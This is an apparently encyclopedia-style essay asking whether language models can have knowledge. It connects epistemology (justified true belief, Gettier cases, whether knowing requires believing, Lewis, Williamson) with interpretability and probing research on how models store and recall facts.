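# Whether language models can have knowledge: belief, truth, justification and statistical states

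## What is knowledge supposed to be, and what does a language model store?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how anyone comes to have it. Its usual examples are people, but language models are a new kind of case. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them factual questions that they would once have asked a teacher or looked up in a reference book. Many of the answers are correct. A teacher who gives a correct answer usually knows it, while a reference book records what its authors knew but knows nothing itself. Whether a language model is more like the teacher or the book depends partly on what knowledge requires and partly on what the model contains.

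### Justified true belief

The knowledge discussed here is propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. Someone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas has propositional knowledge. Knowing how to ride a bicycle seems to be a different kind of knowledge, and so does knowing Vancouver or one's neighbour.

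Philosophers who try to analyse propositional knowledge look for conditions that are each necessary for it and together sufficient. The best-known attempt is the justified true belief analysis, or JTB. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set it out in order to attack it. On this analysis a person knows a proposition exactly when

1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it;
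3. the person has justification for believing it.

Gettier found accounts similar to the justified true belief (JTB) analysis in Roderick Chisholm, who required "adequate evidence", and in A. J. Ayer, who required "the right to be sure". Textbooks often call JTB the traditional view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes that label as a convenient fiction, since the people who spelled out the analysis were mostly its twentieth-century critics.

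The truth condition is the least disputed. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. A claim can meet this condition without proof. For example, a coin may have landed heads even if nobody ever checks. The belief condition rules out knowing something one rejects or has taken no position on. Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking one answer is more likely.

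The standard reason for requiring justification as well as true belief is that a true belief can be a lucky guess. Suppose William flips a coin and feels sure, on no basis, that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but hardly anyone would say he knew it. Plato's *Theaetetus* has an older example, in which a lawyer's tricks lead a jury to a belief that happens to be correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes the philosopher Keith Lehrer making the same point, that someone who accepts something without evidence and turns out to be right still doesn't know it.

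A belief is justified if it has adequate support, though philosophers disagree about what that support consists in. The believer need not have defended the belief. Most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five equals ten, and would struggle to if asked, but they still know it.

### Gettier's counterexample

Gettier's three-page paper contains two stories that depend on the same two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, validly deduces another from it, and accepts the conclusion for that reason, they are justified in believing the conclusion too.

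In the first story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The deduction is valid, so Smith is justified in believing its conclusion.

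In fact, the company will hire Smith, who is unaware that he has ten coins in his own pocket. The conclusion is therefore true, and Smith believes it with justification, but he does not know it. Its truth depends on the coins in his own pocket, while he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket and a false belief about who would get the job.

The story shows that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. Each could still be necessary, and most epistemologists hold that it is, according to the January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this majority view, a language model that lacked beliefs, or lacked justification for them, would lack knowledge. A model with justified true beliefs might still lack knowledge, because its beliefs could be true by luck, like Smith's.

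Cases of this kind are much older than the 1963 paper. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and finds real water under a rock. Requiring that the believer not reason from anything false is an obvious repair, but an insufficient one, because some cases seem to involve no reasoning. Henry drives through a county where, unknown to him, nearly all the "barns" along the road are painted fronts. He looks at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and rests on good eyesight, but he would have believed the same thing if he had looked at any of the fronts nearby. Other repairs require that the person would not hold the belief if it were false (sensitivity) or that the belief could not easily have been false (safety).

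Some philosophers also recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer seems to be the number who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Machine-learning researchers have mostly used the word in roughly this sense. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace this usage to a 2019 test in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may answer "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. This leaves it unclear what produced the first answer, though researchers can at least examine the model's internal states to investigate.

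### From training text to an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. The weights have no useful values until training sets them.

The first stage is pretraining. The developers cut a vast quantity of text, often trillions of words, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

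P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The weights gradually move towards values that make "Austin" probable after certain stretches of text, without anyone entering "Austin is the capital of Texas" into a table.

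Pretraining produces a base model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as good at continuing text plausibly but unable to follow instructions reliably or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example requests with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, which favours helpful and honest answers. Post-training also changes the model's weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

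When the model receives the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists, using information from the other tokens in the passage. The temporary numbers produced along the way are called activations. The model uses the last of them to compute its probabilities for the next token. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

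In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this example inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret and looked for groups of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. The group for Dallas increased activity in the group for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" made the model more likely to answer "Austin". In parallel, a shortcut led to Austin without going through Texas.

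Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the model produced the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas group with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". These interventions are stronger evidence than the diagram, which is based on a stand-in that copies the model imperfectly. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The Dallas trace therefore establishes that a model can reach a fact this way, but not how often models do.

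### Three things a "statistical state" can be

Much of the argument about knowledge in language models is about whether a merely statistical state could count as knowledge. "Statistical state" can mean a lasting pattern in the weights, an activation that exists only while the model processes a text, or the model's probabilities for the next token. Experiments show that these three do not always coincide.

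A pattern in the weights is the nearest thing to a stored fact, but a model can't always produce a fact that its weights encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could correctly answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. For example, a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig may fail when asked which famous band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer without first generating intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models could recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not produce directly.

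Calderon and colleagues inferred what the models store from their outputs under favourable conditions. They did not examine the weights, which the makers of the leading models keep private. Their demanding standard for "knows" measures how robust a true answer is. This is more than the fill-in-the-blank test measured, but still less than JTB requires, because the standard doesn't mention justification.

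Researchers commonly study activations with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. For instance, they might record the activations while a model processes thousands of answers, label each answer as correct or incorrect, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They then test the probe on answers that were not in its training data.

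Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to compare what a model's activations contain with what its output probabilities reveal. They define a model's knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", take every pair of one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, such as Paris and London. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

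K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the output probabilities or from a probe. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe did better in all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

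Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but that name may be too strong. A successful probe shows only that activations carry information about something, as Millière and Buckner point out. For the activations to represent that thing, the model must also use the information, and testing whether it does requires an intervention, like the swap of Texas for California. The 9% fit this requirement poorly, since whatever the probe found there had not led to a single correct answer.

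A probe may also be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found, by disrupting parts of a model's internal processing, that the components a correct answer depends on are also crucial to some hallucinations (plausible but false statements), those that arise from strong associations. The activations seemed to reflect whether the model was drawing on stored material more than whether its answer was true. If that is right, a probe could score well just because most of what a model recalls is correct.

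The distribution over next tokens is the easiest state to observe and also the easiest to misread. A probability of 0.9 for "Austin" measures how likely that token is to come next in the text, not how confident the model is that Austin is the capital. A reply could also begin with "The capital is" or "It's" and go on to express the same proposition, so those openings take some of the probability. The model's probability for an answer of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so longer wordings tend to have lower probabilities whether or not they are true. Millière and Buckner report the objection that there is no known method for deriving a degree of belief in a proposition from token probabilities.

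### Which system is supposed to know

"The model" is ambiguous too. It may mean the base model, the assistant that post-training turns it into, or an assistant that can also search the web and run other tools.

A base model and the assistant trained from it can differ in whether they decline to answer. Pretraining always calls for a guess at the next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's trained assistant that makes it decline by default, citing a lack of information. Other activations switch the circuit off when a question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it stays on for the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the assistant stated that Batkin plays chess. The assistant sometimes makes the same kind of error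 without intervention, when it recognizes a name but has little other information about the person.

When an assistant looks up the capital of Texas online, the answer becomes part of the text it is processing. The fact need not be in the model's weights, and the support for the answer includes a web page. Calderon and colleagues exclude tools from their tests because they want to find out what the model itself has encoded. There is a separate dispute about whether any of these systems is the knower, or only the people who use them.

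### "It only predicts tokens"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot reason, believe or know because developers train it to predict the next token and it therefore does nothing else. If this argument were sound, all these distinctions would be irrelevant. They object that it leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and that the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does.

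Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) develop the point about post-training in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* by comparing two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy and improved it as one by adding colours and moulds. On their view, it is now a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker designed it to displace water and has apparently never reworked the basic product for lubrication, so they think it remains a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

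That argument does not apply to the base model, which has had no further training. The case for the base model has to rest on the difference between what a model is trained to do and a description of what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that does not explain why the first is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg. Anthropic's researchers found a real example when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise word by word, but they found activations for the rhyme word "rabbit" before the second line had begun. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Training on one token at a time had produced a model that prepared several words ahead in about half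 the poems they examined.

Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as an opponent. He calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does, but adds that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before. Shanahan and Grzankowski's group disagree more about how to describe the models' abilities than about what those abilities are.

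A better argument for sceptics is that a trained model relies on shallow pattern matching, filling in between memorised examples, and fails when a problem differs too much from them. Millière and Buckner take this seriously and cite evidence that superficial changes of wording can make performance collapse. But only a study of the trained system can show whether the claim is true, and that may vary from one fact to the next. Even within a single answer about the capital of Texas, the researchers found both the two-step route and the shortcut.

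## Can someone know something without believing it?

Most epistemologists hold that nobody can know a proposition without believing it, a view called the entailment thesis. They seldom argue for it. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) complain that its defenders mostly wait for counterexamples and then explain them away.

The thesis that knowledge requires belief has some appeal. It would be odd to say that a woman knows she has hands but doesn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, add that knowing is partly a matter of the mind fitting the world, and that a person who doesn't believe a truth has failed to fit the world in that respect. They also answer an old objection based on the remark "I don't believe it, I know it". People can say "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it" too, even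 though anyone who has all of the money has some of it. In both cases, the speaker is only rejecting a description that is too weak.

### A pupil who thinks he is guessing

The best-known counterexample comes from a 1966 paper by the philosopher Colin Radford. Jean feels quite certain he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year of Elizabeth I's death, he gets many right, though he feels he is guessing. His score surprises him, and he concludes that he does know some English history.

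Radford thinks that Jean knew these dates all along, because he could produce them only as a result of having learned and retained them. Radford later summarized the argument as "He remembers, so he knows." But Jean had no confidence that Elizabeth died in 1603 and thought he was picking a number, so Radford argues that he knew the date without believing it. William was in the opposite position, because he believed that his coin would land tails but had no reason to.

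Most defenders of the entailment thesis replied that Jean can't know the dates, because he doesn't believe them. David Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test a theory on. He also suggested that Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs, one that Elizabeth died in 1603 and one that she didn't, and that people mistake the second for a lack of the first. Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers taught that knowledge is justified true belief had lived on "a restricted diet of examples". By the mid-1970s the discussion had largely died out, with both sides still relying on their intuitions.

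### Asking people who are not philosophers

Radford and his critics largely agreed that the answer depended on what English speakers would say, but they didn't ask any. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel eventually asked passers-by on the University of Wisconsin's Madison campus, offering them candy bars. They wrote five stories, including an adaptation of Radford's in which Kate has studied hard for a history exam and panics at the last question. Each person read one story and was asked either whether the character knows something or whether the character believes it. Thirty people answered each version.

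| Story | Proposition | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate's mind goes blank and she writes "1603" as a guess | Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Juliet, a professor, accepts good evidence about student athletes but treats them as less intelligent | They are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just watched a horror film about creatures in taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on | Only water will come out | 83% | 30% |
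| Ben has read about a bridge closure but drives towards the bridge, absorbed in his music | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Tim explains away two years of signs that his wife is having an affair | She is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. In the individual cases, the difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie, but not for Ben or Tim.

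Kate's case is weaker evidence of knowledge without belief than the table suggests. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked other people whether Kate "thinks" that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, and "think" is often the everyday word for what philosophers call belief. The researchers suspect that some people took "thinks" to mean "guesses". Changing "believe" to "think" made little difference to the answers about Juliet, Jamie and Ben.

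They want to show only that the entailment thesis isn't obvious enough to accept without argument. They estimate that perhaps half of people share their view, and when they asked in the abstract whether someone can know a thing without believing it, 21 out of 40 people said yes. A survey can't establish what knowledge is, and they don't claim that it can.

### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Rose and Schaffer point out that "believe" has two senses. An occurrent belief is a thought that someone is consciously endorsing, while a dispositional belief is information that is available to the mind for endorsement. A sleeping adult still knows that seven plus five is twelve, without consciously endorsing anything. If knowledge required occurrent belief, people would know very little at any given moment. Rose and Schaffer therefore argue that the thesis that knowledge entails belief has to be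 about dispositional belief.

They argue that, in that sense, Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. She stored the date when she was studying, it seems to guide what she writes, and she will probably recall it once she calms down. Rose and Schaffer hold that the information is available to her even though she can't recall it when asked, because something can prevent a disposition from showing itself without removing it. A fragile glass in good packaging is still fragile, even though it doesn't shatter when someone hits it. Kate's panic blocks her recall in a similar way.

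They tested this reply with their own questionnaires. First they repeated Kate's story but asked each participant both questions, to see whether the same person would attribute knowledge and deny belief. Just over half did, which strengthened the case against the entailment thesis.

Then they tried to steer people towards dispositional belief in three ways. In one version, they asked whether Kate still believed the date "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", even if she couldn't access it, and 61% said she both knew and believed it. In another, they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" it, and 55% said she both knew and believed it. The third version added a friend, Dave, who had studied with Kate and then slept through the exam. People were first asked whether the sleeping Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said he did. After that, 47% said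 Kate both knew and believed it.

The first version comes close to giving people the answer, since the story already states that Kate learned the date. The second may ask about something other than belief, as Buckwalter, Rose and Turri acknowledge in *Belief through thick and thin* (2013). Someone who has never considered whether there are elephants on the Moon is disposed to believe that there are none, but may not believe it until they consider the question. The version with Dave is the best of the three because it keeps the question about Kate in plain words. It also had the weakest result, since the most common response fell short of a majority, at 47%. In all three versions, roughly a fifth of people still said that Kate knew without believing, which Rose and Schaffer suspect is mostly noise.

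They treat Juliet differently because she has a lasting mental conflict rather than a temporary block. They suspected that people's disapproval of her prejudice was affecting their answers, so they replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but goes through her whole Wednesday routine. Answers varied, and the most common, at 37%, was that she neither knew nor believed it was Wednesday. This supports their suspicion, but they admit it doesn't settle the matter. If moral judgement is a proper part of how people use "know" and "believe" rather than a bias, Juliet may be a real counterexample.

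### A dog, God and a cash register

*God Knows (But does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, 2012) describes four further studies, which used stories without anything like Kate's panic. The characters included a dog, God and a cash register. Cassie, the dog, is a border collie who barks four times when someone asks her what two plus two is. Buckwalter and colleagues report that 28% of people said that Cassie knows that 2+2=4 but does not believe it. Of those who said she knows it, 53% did not say she believes it.

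Cassie's case is a problem for Rose and Schaffer because nothing is blocking her access to the sum, and the question isn't about a particular moment when she fails to think of it. But 28% is a minority, and Murray and colleagues treated anything not significantly above 20% as noise. It's also unclear what people meant when they said she knows the sum, and some may have meant only that she knows how to do the trick.

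The strongest result came from a story about a human character, Karen. Her parents taught her that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and she accepts this. At university she learns that the Earth revolves around the sun, answers "true" to that statement in her physics exam, and gets full marks. Of the people who read this, 46% said that she knows that the Earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. But the story states outright that Karen "holds" the opposite, which practically rules out the answer that she believes it. People may also credit her with knowledge because they assume that everybody knows this fact.

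William Alston suggested in *Does God have Beliefs?* that philosophers attribute beliefs to God largely because they define knowledge as a kind of belief. If God's knowledge is justified true belief, then God must have beliefs, but nobody supposes that God has them in addition to knowledge. Buckwalter and colleagues describe the results of the other experiments as comparable to those for the dog. They left the cash register out of their own follow-up because it raises deep questions about what has a mind and what people mean when they apply mental words to machines. Anyone who cites these surveys as evidence that machines have knowledge would have to answer the same questions.

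Murray and colleagues explain the pattern with the conviction account, which says that belief requires mental assent and knowledge doesn't. On this account, Karen has the information but doesn't assent to it. Buckwalter and colleagues accept much of this, but apply it only to what they call thick belief. Thin belief requires only that someone represents a proposition as true and stores it as information, while thick belief adds something like emotional endorsement, open avowal or a readiness to act. To test for thin belief, Buckwalter and colleagues asked people whether the character thinks "at least on some level" that the proposition is true. They report that people then answered as though knowledge entails belief.

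Thin belief rescues the entailment thesis by making belief much less demanding. The thesis then requires only that a knower represent the proposition as true. Buckwalter and colleagues remark that it sounds strange to say that a very simple organism or a computer "believes" the information it represents, but much less strange to say that it thinks it on some level. They leave open whether thin belief requires more than representation. If it doesn't, the entailment thesis may rule out rather few candidates for knowledge.

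### What could replace belief?

Anyone who denies that knowledge requires belief needs to explain how a knower differs from a lucky guesser. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel borrow an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held in 1949 that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about student athletes, though she usually doesn't. Knowledge would then require only that the information be stored and available to guide action, while belief would also require that the person use it fairly consistently.

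Rose and Schaffer object that this account predicts a gap between knowledge and belief in all five stories, since each features someone with the capacity but without a steady tendency, yet the survey found a significant gap in only three. The objection is fair but not strong, because with thirty people per question, even Tim's twenty-point gap can fail to reach significance.

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, went further and dropped justification as well as belief as a requirement for knowledge. He argued that justification isn't enough, because someone with a lottery ticket has excellent reason to think it will lose, and better reason the more tickets there are, but never knows it will. He also argued that justification isn't always necessary, because people still know things after forgetting their reasons, and can name someone from their face without being able to say which features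 they are relying on. Lewis mentions a timid student, much like Jean, who knows the answer but has too little confidence to believe it.

On Lewis's definition, a person knows a proposition exactly when their evidence rules out every possibility in which the proposition is false, apart from those that the people discussing the matter may properly ignore. Evidence here means the person's perceptual experience and memory, and it rules out a possibility if that experience or memory would have been different had the possibility been real.

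Kate's exam illustrates this, provided that her memory includes a date that she can't recall just now. If Elizabeth had died in 1602 and Kate's textbook had reported it correctly, Kate would have a different date in her memory, so her evidence rules this possibility out. If Elizabeth had died in 1602 but the textbook had misprinted the year as 1603, Kate's memory would be just as it is, so her evidence can't rule this out. But Lewis allows people to assume, unless something indicates otherwise, that perception, memory and the word of others are working normally. Kate may therefore ignore the possibility of a misprint, so she knows the date.

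Other rules restrict what people may ignore. They may never ignore what is actually the case, so only truths can be known. Nor may they ignore a possibility that closely resembles one they have to take seriously. This explains why people don't know that their lottery ticket will lose, since every ticket is relevantly like the one that will win. It also explains why Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, since nearly all the "barns" around him are painted fronts. Belief and justification return only in the rule that people may not ignore a possibility they believe, or ought to believe, to be real.

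Lewis's definition implies that everyone knows every mathematical truth, because such a truth is not false in any possibility and so evidence has nothing to rule out. Lewis accepts this and says that people may fail to recognise such a truth in the words that express it. The definition also implies that a detective whose evidence rules out everyone but the butler knows that the butler did it, even if she has never put the clues together. Lewis tried to soften such consequences by allowing that a person's knowledge may be divided into compartments. Spectre (2018) argues in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* that Lewis must then give up at least one of two essential features of his account: that sceptical doubts destroy everyday knowledge when they become relevant, and that what someone knows is true in every relevant possibility.

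As the detective example shows, a person can have evidence that settles a question without having settled it. The belief condition marked this difference, so Lewis's definition, which leaves out belief, needs another way to mark it.

### Knowledge first

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the main work of knowledge-first epistemology, Timothy Williamson accepts the entailment thesis, that anyone who knows a proposition believes it. But he denies that belief is more basic than knowledge, or that philosophers can analyze knowledge as belief plus truth, justification and some further condition.

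Williamson compares the relation between knowledge and belief to that between being red and being coloured. Everything red is coloured, but being red can't be analysed as being coloured plus some separate property, because the only property that would suffice is being red itself. Similarly, belief may be necessary for knowledge without being a component of it. He takes knowledge to be a mental state in its own right, the most general of the states that a person can be in only if the relevant proposition is true. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are more specific states of this kind.

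If Williamson is right, something that has no beliefs has no knowledge either. But his view affects the order in which one might investigate the two. On the traditional analysis, one would find out whether a dog knows where its ball is by checking separately for belief, truth and justification. Williamson's view allows someone to recognise first that the dog knows, and to conclude from this that it has a belief.

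People may judge that someone knows something without first judging that they believe it. In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) argue that the capacity to represent others as knowing things is more basic than the capacity to represent them as believing things. They cite evidence that children represent knowledge earlier in their development than belief, and that adults are quicker to judge whether someone knows something than whether someone believes it. In some patients, the capacity to represent knowledge may survive when the capacity to represent belief is damaged. They also say that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief.

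The claim about primates is the most open to challenge. The commentary *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates* (2021) cites experiments in which great apes and macaques looked in advance towards where someone falsely believed an object was. This suggests that apes and monkeys keep track of beliefs as well as knowledge, and that both abilities are evolutionarily old. The evidence from children and from adults' response times does not depend on what other primates can do.

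Phillips and colleagues also argue that children and animals represent knowledge itself, not a simpler stand-in for it. They represent others as knowing only what is true, they distinguish knowledge from merely having a true belief, and they don't tie it to a single sense such as sight. They can also represent someone else as knowing something they don't, as when a child who has no idea what is in a box understands that her mother knows. Phillips and colleagues think the capacity is for working out whom to learn from.

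None of this shows that knowledge can exist without belief. People may be able to recognise knowledge without recognising belief even if knowledge always includes belief, just as they could recognise water long before they could recognise the hydrogen in it. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* does argue from how the brain attributes knowledge to a conclusion about what knowledge is, but its argument covers only the small range of cases in which researchers understand how the brain does this. The proposal by Phillips and colleagues may still explain the questionnaire results. If people can credit Kate with knowing something without first asking what she believes, it's less surprising that many of them then denied that she believes it.

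### When it is doubtful that something has beliefs

A defender of knowledge in language models can use Radford's argument to avoid the question of belief only if some other state carries the information. If Kate had never learned the date and had written "1603" by pure chance, Radford would have no reason to say that she knew it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that her answer came from a trace of what she had learned, and they suspect that nobody has the capacity to use information without at least a slight tendency to use it. Lewis relies on memory and perceptual experience as basic evidence. He would admit other kinds if there are any, but a language model would need to have something that plays this role.

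In a language model, this would have to be something that training left in the weights and that helps produce the answer. Some experiments on stored facts fit Kate's case quite well. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested recovered many stored facts only after generating some reasoning, much as a pupil may recall a date when given a moment to think. The "hidden knowledge" that Gekhman and colleagues reported fits less well, because in some cases the model never produced the answer that the probe had ranked first. Jean, by contrast, gave the right dates, and Radford said that Jean knew them because he could give them.

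If a model has a state that carries a fact and guides its answers, whether that state is a belief depends on how much belief requires. It might count as a thin belief. On the conviction account, it would also need something like assent to be a belief, but it could be knowledge without assent. Either way, researchers first have to find the state through experiments on the model's internal workings.

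## Do language models have states that work as beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and their theories point to different ways of finding out whether a language model has any.

### Three theories of belief

On the representational theory, someone who believes that Austin is the capital of Texas has an internal state that represents it as the capital. The state must also have suitable causes, such as reading a map, and must affect the person's reasoning and actions. A supporter of this theory would look inside a model to find out whether it has beliefs, because the model might answer correctly without having such states.

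On the dispositional theory, a belief is a pattern in what someone says, does and is inclined to do. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version he calls superficialism. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) describes it as the view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour, whatever the underlying architecture. On this view, a model believes that Austin is the capital of Texas if it gives that answer in many different wordings, relies on it when planning a trip, and corrects a user who says Houston. A model that answers "Berlin" to one wording of a question and "Hamburg" to another is at best a borderline case of belief.

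Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson hold that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that beliefs best explain. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true, because otherwise her words would make no sense. In David Lewis's more forgiving version, the interpreter also attributes to her the mistakes that anyone with her evidence and training would have made. On this view, a language model has beliefs if they explain its output better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that the model is playing a part, as a chatbot does when it writes fluently as a flat-earther at a user's request.

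A machine can have beliefs under one of these theories but not another. For example, a machine that looked up every reply in an impossibly large table would have beliefs under the dispositional theory if its replies were good enough, but not under the representational theory.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs in a model's internal states. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by letting them choose which of two claims will earn them a dollar if it is true, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from behaviour alone, which is less convincing now that models carry out long tasks as agents. Their other reason was that researchers can read and alter every number in a model, while nobody can do the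 equivalent with a brain. That still holds for any model whose weights are available.

### Does a belief have to aim at truth?

A state can represent something without being a belief. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without error, but believing it would be defective simply because the belief is false. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this difference in *Are Language Models Rational?* to argue that a base model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its internal states serve to predict how text continues, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose better than a true one if it gave better predictions.

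Post-training partly rewards truthfulness, so being true can become part of the purpose of a model's states. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. They admit that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

The argument against base models may also wrongly rule out human beliefs. Natural selection favoured brains that helped people survive and reproduce, and a useful false belief would have done that too. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same comparison with natural selection to show that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Someone might reply that human perception has a truth-related function of its own, but a defender of base models could say the same of any part of the network that improves predictions by getting the facts right.

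### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that researchers judge a candidate state by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that most of the statements the state marks as true are true, on subjects where the model ought to do well. A state that tracked only the length of a sentence would fail. Belief in general doesn't require accuracy, since a person deceived by a demon about everything would still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that it might be philosophically better to require reasonable beliefs than accurate ones, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better than merely reasonable ones.

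Researchers have to use settled facts to test whether a model's internal state represents truth, and these facts also tend to be widely accepted and easy to check online. A state that tracked wide acceptance instead of truth could therefore pass the test.

Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found a failure of this kind in a probe built by the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probe had been trained to tell true statements from false ones, using examples without negations. On common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, even if they first trained it on other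 negated sentences. The probe therefore hadn't identified what the model took to be true.

Uniformity requires the same state to separate true from false claims across different subjects. A state that did this for claims about which number is larger, but not for claims about the locations of cities, would fail. There is some evidence that real models don't fully meet this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities was different for affirmative and negative sentences.

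Uniformity is the most doubtful of the criteria for belief. A person can have beliefs about cities even if her brain stores them differently from her beliefs about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call the criterion pragmatic and accept that a model without a uniform state might still have beliefs in some sense. The criterion is mainly useful to researchers, who could use a uniform state to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer.

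Use requires the model to rely on the state, as a person relies on a belief, when it generates an answer. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made the model recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. Some of the "hidden knowledge" that Gekhman and colleagues reported may fail this test. If altering the state that their probe had read changed nothing the model did, the state would not be a belief by this standard.

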